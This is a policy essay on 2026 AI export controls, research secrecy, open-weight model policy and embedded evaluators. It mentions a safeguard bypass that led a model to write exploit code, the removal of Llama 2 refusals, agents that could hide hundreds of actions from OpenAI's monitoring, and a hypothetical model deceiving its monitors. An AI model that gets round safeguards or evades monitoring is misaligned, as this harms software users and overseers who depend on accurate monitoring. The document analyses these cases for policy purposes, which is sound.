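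The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally removed most of it, including the classification for weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the department had tried a far broader control on two models.

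### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

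On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not explain what had created that risk, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

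The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. By Friday evening, an engineer on a work visa would have needed a federal licence to use Fable, even if their job was to improve it.

Anthropic could not reliably check each customer's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard.

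The two sides disagreed about what led to the order. The administration said Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to take them seriously. Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that every one it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass gave hackers almost nothing new. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others with the Amazon report to check.

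Earlier in the year, the government had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that anger at the company was part of the motive. But the government asked OpenAI to limit its next release too, which suggests that officials were also worried about hacking.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked for the evidence and asked whether open-weight models still on the internet had the same abilities.

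On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained restricted, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

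Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on how it releases future models. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocks the bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

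In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. S&P Global (2026) reported that the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

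### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order depended on two new legal claims: that a model is controlled "technology" and that letting someone use it counts as exporting it.

The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify the other items in this case, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

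The second claim is weaker because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person, and someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a customer can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and the export rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

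Access to the weights themselves probably counts as a release. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the few employees who handle the weights and weakest for the millions of customers.

Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may not settle the question.

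The order's scope also didn't match its stated purpose. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited names particular countries, but he required a licence for every foreigner. Unless the company checks everyone's identity, a ban on all foreigners works no better than a ban on a few nationalities, because Chinese spies who hide their nationality will also hide that they are foreign.

BIS took a more conventional approach in its November rule on rented computing power. The chips in a data centre now need a licence if it provides companies based in China with computing power equivalent to at least about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule could hinder a company training a large model, but a hacking group needs only a few dozen chips to run one.

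### What controls keep from hackers

The case for restricting access is that the best American models are much better at hacking than any model a foreign state can download. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed-weight models |
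|---|---|---|
| Full control gained through 41 recent browser flaws | None | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated company | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

An attacker can make up for part of the gap by trying repeatedly. If each attempt on the simulated company has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best models. Attempts are cheap, at about £65 each on a similar simulation, according to a March estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But current models produce a lot of detectable activity when they attack, so a real defender might notice before the tenth attempt. Repetition may never help with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 failed every time.

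The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so a hacker with an ordinary account would get less help than the table suggests. This weakens the argument for cutting off foreigners' access to a well-guarded public model. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5 because its safeguards are lighter. Anthropic was already giving that model only to selected defenders.

Controls on American models also can't stop state hackers from using models they already have. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who run AI on cloud servers they have broken into. The victim pays for the computing power, and no developer sees the hackers' requests or has an account to close. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says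 that China's open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight". The wider debate about openness includes whether developers should publish such models at all.

Vapor Panda's October campaign shows how much hackers can attempt without relying mainly on an American model. It had almost seven times as many targets as the campaign Anthropic had disclosed a year earlier. Still, the hackers whose logs Hunt.io found used Claude alongside DeepSeek, although Anthropic bans Chinese customers. They may have thought Claude was better for some tasks, or just convenient. If they needed it, stricter identity checks would have hindered them somewhat, while disrupting everyone else much less than a worldwide shutdown.

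Limits on access to AI models can delay a state's use of the newest hacking abilities, probably by months. The delay is useful when defenders use the time to patch software.

### Allies without access

The June order also cut off defenders' access to the models. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. They also waited longest to regain some of the models. When Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations and was still talking to officials about access for its international partners.

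Losing the two new models for eighteen days did little lasting damage, especially since they had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The loss would matter more if a hospital system or power company relied on such a model to find intruders in its network, because a foreign state could time an attack for a shutdown.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can solve this by building their own models. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. As cheaper forms of protection, they suggest that an ally could negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers it controls, share the cost of regional capacity, or keep an open-weight model in reserve.

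An open-weight model kept in reserve is the quickest option to arrange, because a government can download it today and no foreign government can switch it off. But the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so an ally worried about losing American access would be relying on software from the country whose hackers it most fears. It can test the model for back doors, although current methods can't guarantee finding them all. American controls that cut off allies make that risk seem more acceptable.

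A guarantee of access would be better for both sides. The United States could exempt named allied agencies and infrastructure operators in advance, much as Lutnick's June list did for American organisations. It could also promise to notify them before withdrawing access, unless a model posed an immediate danger. The exemption would need to cover their foreign staff. Exempting more organisations would also give foreign intelligence services more places from which to misuse the model, so the government could reasonably ask those organisations to secure their accounts and keep records of use.

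## What secrecy costs research and who bears it

Sealed research networks and bans on foreign customers cause losses that don't appear in any security budget. A developer that hides its methods from China also hides them from universities, smaller companies and the outside researchers who might find its mistakes. How much is lost depends on what the developer closes off.

### Five kinds of openness

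"Openness" covers at least five decisions that a developer can make separately.

| Decision | What a state would learn | What closing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | How to train or run better models, if it has the chips | Others repeat the work, and universities fall behind |
| Releasing weights | A working model that it can retrain and strip of safeguards | Outsiders can't examine the model's internals or run it on their own machines |
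| Publishing safety findings | Weaknesses it could exploit, and occasionally a useful training method | Other developers repeat known mistakes, and the public can't judge the danger |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Nothing directly, but it has more people to recruit and another organisation to hack | Nobody independent can check the company's claims |
| Free talk among colleagues | Whatever a recruited or careless employee hears | Research slows, and people miss dangers that cross team boundaries |

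Companies combine these in different ways. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. Anthropic keeps its weights closed but publishes a good deal of safety research. An argument for closing one of the five often doesn't apply to the others, since a company can guard its weights closely and still publish its safety test results.

American companies used to publish far more of their methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture and training data out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Commercial rivalry explains much of this change, so better relations with China would probably not reverse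 it.

### The case for secrecy

Keeping information secret protects a developer from a foreign state only if the state doesn't already have it and wouldn't soon discover it independently. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had produced similar abilities. DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's outputs, as David Sacks alleged. But OpenAI had also shown that this kind of training worked, which it could not have hidden while selling the product.

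Withholding a paper achieves little if a foreign service can read the company's internal messages or hire its former staff. A company with weak security that withholds its research therefore gives up all the research benefits of publishing but gets only part of the protection.

The value of keeping a technique secret also depends on whether a foreign state could use it. A technique that helps only with a hundred thousand chips is less useful to China than one that gets more out of a few thousand. By this test, methods that save computing power are most worth guarding.

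Finally, the harm that secrecy prevents has to outweigh the research lost, and developers are poor judges of whether it does. A developer tends to keep too many secrets because withholding a discovery protects its commercial advantage, while researchers elsewhere bear most of the loss. When a company says a finding is too dangerous to publish, outsiders have good reason to ask whether it is also protecting its profits.

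The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of the most capable models and for recent methods that save a lot of computing power. It is much weaker for most safety findings, which usually help everyone affected by the models more than they help a rival.

### The case for openness

The oldest argument for openness is that research moves faster when people can build on one another's results. The economist Heidi Williams measured this in genetics, using human genes that the American company Celera sequenced around 2000. Celera restricted their use by contract until the public genome project sequenced the same genes, at most about two years later. Williams found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap persisted after the genes became public. AI may differ, because a well-funded laboratory can often reinvent a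 method that others keep secret. Start-ups and universities without the chips for large experiments are less able to do so, and therefore bear more of the loss.

Publishing speeds up AI progress, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. It also helps Chinese developers move faster, though American developers benefit from what Chinese developers publish.

The need for outside checking is a better argument for openness, since it holds whether or not one wants faster progress. Lermen et al. needed Meta's released weights to show how easily Llama 2-Chat's refusals can be removed. Outsiders who study a closed model depend on what the company gives them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, neither of which ordinary customers get. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and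 OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Defences against distillation restrict outside researchers further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", a function Anthropic introduced in October to stop users from modifying a conversation's history. This makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, but it could also hinder researchers who edit a conversation to see how a small change affects the model's behaviour.

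Openness can also keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or stops offering it after a letter from the Commerce Secretary. But leading open-weight models are expensive to train too, so customers still depend on a handful of companies for new ones.

The last argument concerns adoption abroad. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) said that American companies had lost their lead in open models to Chinese ones. Cheap Chinese models now undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even large American companies use them, because they can run the models on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

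American secrecy is one reason Chinese AI models have spread. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly for fear that China will copy them through distillation.

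### What compartmentalization does to research

Talking freely with colleagues is the hardest kind of openness to give up. RAND's stricter levels for protecting insights would divide researchers into sealed groups. No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how much this slows the work. The best-known evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

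General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman supervised young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers represented. He recalled that they finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they worked out better methods and finished nine problems in three months. He told the story decades later, and the technicians were gaining experience anyway, so the ninefold improvement is only anecdotal evidence. But the story shows how secrecy can slow research by more than the time spent asking for permission, because people who don't know the purpose of their work can't suggest better ways to do it.

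In Feynman's other, more worrying story, staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had not been told enough physics to know that storing too much enriched uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send him to explain. An AI company could make a similar mistake if one team learned that a model deceives its monitors while a team in another compartment was running the model without being cleared to know.

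Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, held open weekly talks for its scientists despite the misgivings of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and historians often estimate that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Letting scientists talk to each other helped the laboratory build the bomb quickly, but it also made the design easier to steal.

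During the same war, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back inventions that would have built on it. He also found that affected companies moved their patenting into other fields for years afterwards.

If compartments slow an AI developer's research by 10 per cent, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year to a rival that works at full speed. On figures from 80,000 Hours, stealing an insight that halves the computing power needed for training would cut a Chinese rival's lag by about 3.25 months. To break even, the compartments would therefore have to prevent one such theft about every two years and eight months. This rough calculation overstates the benefit of secrecy, because the rival would eventually have found the method anyway,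 while the developer does not recover the lost research time.

A developer can reduce the loss to research by putting only a few projects in compartments and letting the people inside each compartment talk freely. It also needs a rule that staff share warnings about dangerous behaviour across every boundary, even when they can't share the technical details.

### The rule of 1985

The United States also debated research secrecy in the early 1980s, when officials feared that American technology was reaching Moscow through Soviet visitors and scientific journals. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of technology, but very little of it through universities and open research.

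In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set the policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires the government to control the results of federally funded research, it is supposed to classify them, not invent a vaguer category between unrestricted and classified. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but because it is a presidential policy, a president can replace it without Congress.

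Most research at AI companies falls outside the directive. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development. A secret recipe for training Claude or GPT-6 is proprietary by definition. The directive limits what the government may restrict, so it does not prevent companies from keeping their own research secret.

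The export rules similarly depend on whether the researchers are free to publish. A university group that plans to publish its results can generally discuss them with foreign students without a licence. If the group agrees to keep the results secret for a company, it can lose that protection, and showing controlled technology to a student on a visa may then count as a deemed export. Company secrecy can therefore limit who works in a university laboratory.

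The directive also assumed a gap between discovering something and building a product with it. In AI, the same experiment can produce a conference paper and an improvement to a commercial model within weeks, so dividing research into "fundamental" and "applied" does little to identify which research is dangerous.

Its principle that restrictions should be explicit still suits company research. A developer could list the few topics it treats as secret, name the person who decides and give each secret an expiry date. Everything else would be publishable by default. Without a list, cautious researchers have to ask about every paper, and lawyers can refuse permission with little risk to themselves.

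### American policy on open weights

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan told federal agencies to encourage open-weight models but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. It argued that the United States needed leading open models of its own because open models could become global standards in business and research.

A year later, Washington was debating whether to stop Americans from using Chinese models. Just Security's list of proposals includes declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving the models, banning them from government systems and having intelligence agencies send companies warning letters. Fortune (2026) reported that several industry leaders spoke out against a ban. On 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

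The statement had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it and that it had 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and let organisations keep control of their data. They compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They accept that distillation can be misused, but want the law to target unlawful extraction rather than the technique itself.

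Their statement doesn't mention China or Chinese models, so companies could oppose a ban without defending the products it would cover. Many of them also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out the servers. One of the original signatories was CrowdStrike, which a month earlier had accused China of stealing AI capabilities it couldn't build itself.

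The signatories admit that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a developer can do so without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The comparison with open-source software also has limits. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can publish a fix that most users will want to install, but nobody can make a criminal switch to a safer version of a model.

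The White House then planned to exempt American open models from its framework for reviewing advanced models before release, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. According to Xinhua, which relayed American press reports, only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government for voluntary testing. Open models might have to do the same if they made a leap in capability.

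Exempting open models from advance review makes sense while they are clearly weaker than closed ones. But the review matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the model after release. The exemption is safe only if somebody tests for a leap in capability before the weights are public.

Active support has been less consistent. In August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in early September.

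### The China FIREWALL Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Private companies and universities could still use the models on their own machines.

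The security case for such a ban is reasonable. A downloaded model could contain a back door that testers can't find, even if it sends no data to China. The Manhattan Institute also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

The ban on dependent software would be harder to apply. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that an investigation by two House committees found that Anysphere had built the main model of its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot. An agency might buy such a tool from an American company without knowing that it was built on a Chinese model, and the investigators said that the use of Chinese models is difficult to track. Federal scientists who test these models for dangers, as those at NIST's centre do, would need an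 exception.

The costs to research would still be small compared with those of an earlier bill. *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall*, a February 2025 opinion article in The Hill, argued that this bill appeared to forbid Americans even to download Chinese AI technology, which would have kept them from studying DeepSeek's models. Such a ban would also have left American defenders knowing less about models that foreign hackers already use.

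The FIREWALL Act will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Gottheimer could reintroduce the bill from the majority. Republicans also support the idea. The chairmen of the two House committees recommended in November that the government ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

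The same report found that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. A ban without an alternative would push agencies and contractors towards more expensive closed models. To fill the gap, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

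Developers would lose least from that trade if they released models that Chinese companies had already matched. Releasing them would still carry some risk, because weights can reveal design choices that a company still uses, and attacks developed on an old model sometimes work on its successor.

### What guarding a capability is worth

The benefit of secrecy depends partly on how soon someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its combined index of capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of six and a half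 months for the best Chinese models, many of which are open.

Spending hundreds of millions of dollars to protect a model can make sense even if an equivalent is only months away, because later models will need protecting too. A developer that keeps each new model secure for six months stays six months ahead for as long as it keeps developing. If it gave up on security, it would lose nearly all of that lead.

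Chinese developers' lag behind American ones is also partly a result of secrecy. They appear to progress faster by distilling American models, so better protection could lengthen the lag. The lag may be short because companies have guarded their models poorly, so it doesn't prove that guarding them is futile.

An average can also hide large gaps in the abilities that matter most. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of 41 browser flaws, the highest of any open-weight model tested, against 24 per cent for the previous best. But it never gained full control of a browser, which the strongest closed models often did. A company that stopped protecting such a model because K3 matched it on general tests would have let others obtain that ability.

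There is little reason to keep guarding a model once an open one actually matches it. The EU code of practice already makes an exception for models that an open one has surpassed. Developers should treat their secrets the same way, protecting their newest work and publishing older methods that rivals have caught up with. This would give researchers some of what secrecy now withholds, with little loss of security.

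### A safety method that also improves the model

A safety team might find a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users and also makes training cheaper. Something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for it in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and OpenAI later used this approach to turn a base model into ChatGPT.

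Publishing the method would let every developer, including Chinese ones, train more honest models. Americans would benefit from more honest Chinese models too, because a Chinese company's runaway agents could break into an American hospital. Publishing would also help rivals catch up, by an amount that depends on how much computing power the method saves. On the same assumption of 3.25 months for each halving, a saving of 10 per cent would bring a rival about two weeks closer. Few companies could justify withholding a real safety improvement to protect two weeks of lead.

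A method that halves the computing power needed is a harder case. The team could share it privately with other American developers, which would make most leading models safer without giving the method directly to China. But each company that knows the secret is another place to steal it from. If each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. Private sharing would also leave out universities and foreign developers, and companies would want assurance that it doesn't break antitrust law.

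A developer that discovers a safety method protects its lead best by withholding the method from everyone, but then only its own models become safer. Secrecy could be right for a short time if the method would help a rival automate AI research.

The team can immediately publish the evidence that models deceive people and the test that detects the deception, while withholding the training recipe. Other developers would then know they had a problem and could look for their own solutions.

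The team should publish everything if the gain in capability is small. If the gain is large, it should publish the problem and the test, share the recipe with developers that can protect it, and set a date for releasing the rest. A delay of six months to a year would be a sensible start, since rivals may well have found the method by then. Someone outside the product team should have a say in the decision, because a method that saves the company money will always look worth keeping secret.

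### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The attack on Hugging Face began much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

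In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to read that material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

OpenAI had tried a more restricted version between 21 July and 11 August. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents. Both had escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,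 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and a foreign state could try to recruit them. But a few extra people add little to that risk. If 1,000 employees can see valuable research and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing it to a state in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. Adding six evaluators with the same access and the same chance raises it by 0.2 of a percentage point.

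Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported that METR's team at Anthropic had six people. In the same article, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what it produces. On these figures, Anthropic could admit many more people without much added danger.

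Evaluators' level of access matters more than their number. If 30 people can copy a model's weights, letting six evaluators do so too would enlarge the group that poses the greatest security risk by a fifth. Evaluators rarely need that access, because they can question the model, read training records and examine its internals on the company's machines without being able to take a copy away.

Evaluators' employers may be a bigger weakness. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy on its staff could learn about both, and a small non-profit is probably easier to hack than either company. Keeping evaluators' notes and devices on the developer's premises removes much of that danger. Evaluators in sensitive roles should also be vetted like employees with the same access.

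Evaluators can also improve security. METR and Redwood found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw. If evaluators cut the annual chance of a serious theft by even half a percentage point, they would more than offset the 0.2 percentage points they added.

Some restrictions do more to protect a company's reputation than its secrets. An escort can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but can also discourage an engineer from admitting that a safeguard doesn't work. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose any redactions on their own. A developer has good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, but no comparable security reason to stop evaluators from saying that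 they had to leave something out or whether it would have changed their conclusion.

Choosing the evaluator also involves a conflict of interest that security rules don't address. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. A firm that hopes to sell its client's products may be reluctant to report bad news, even if it keeps all of the client's secrets.
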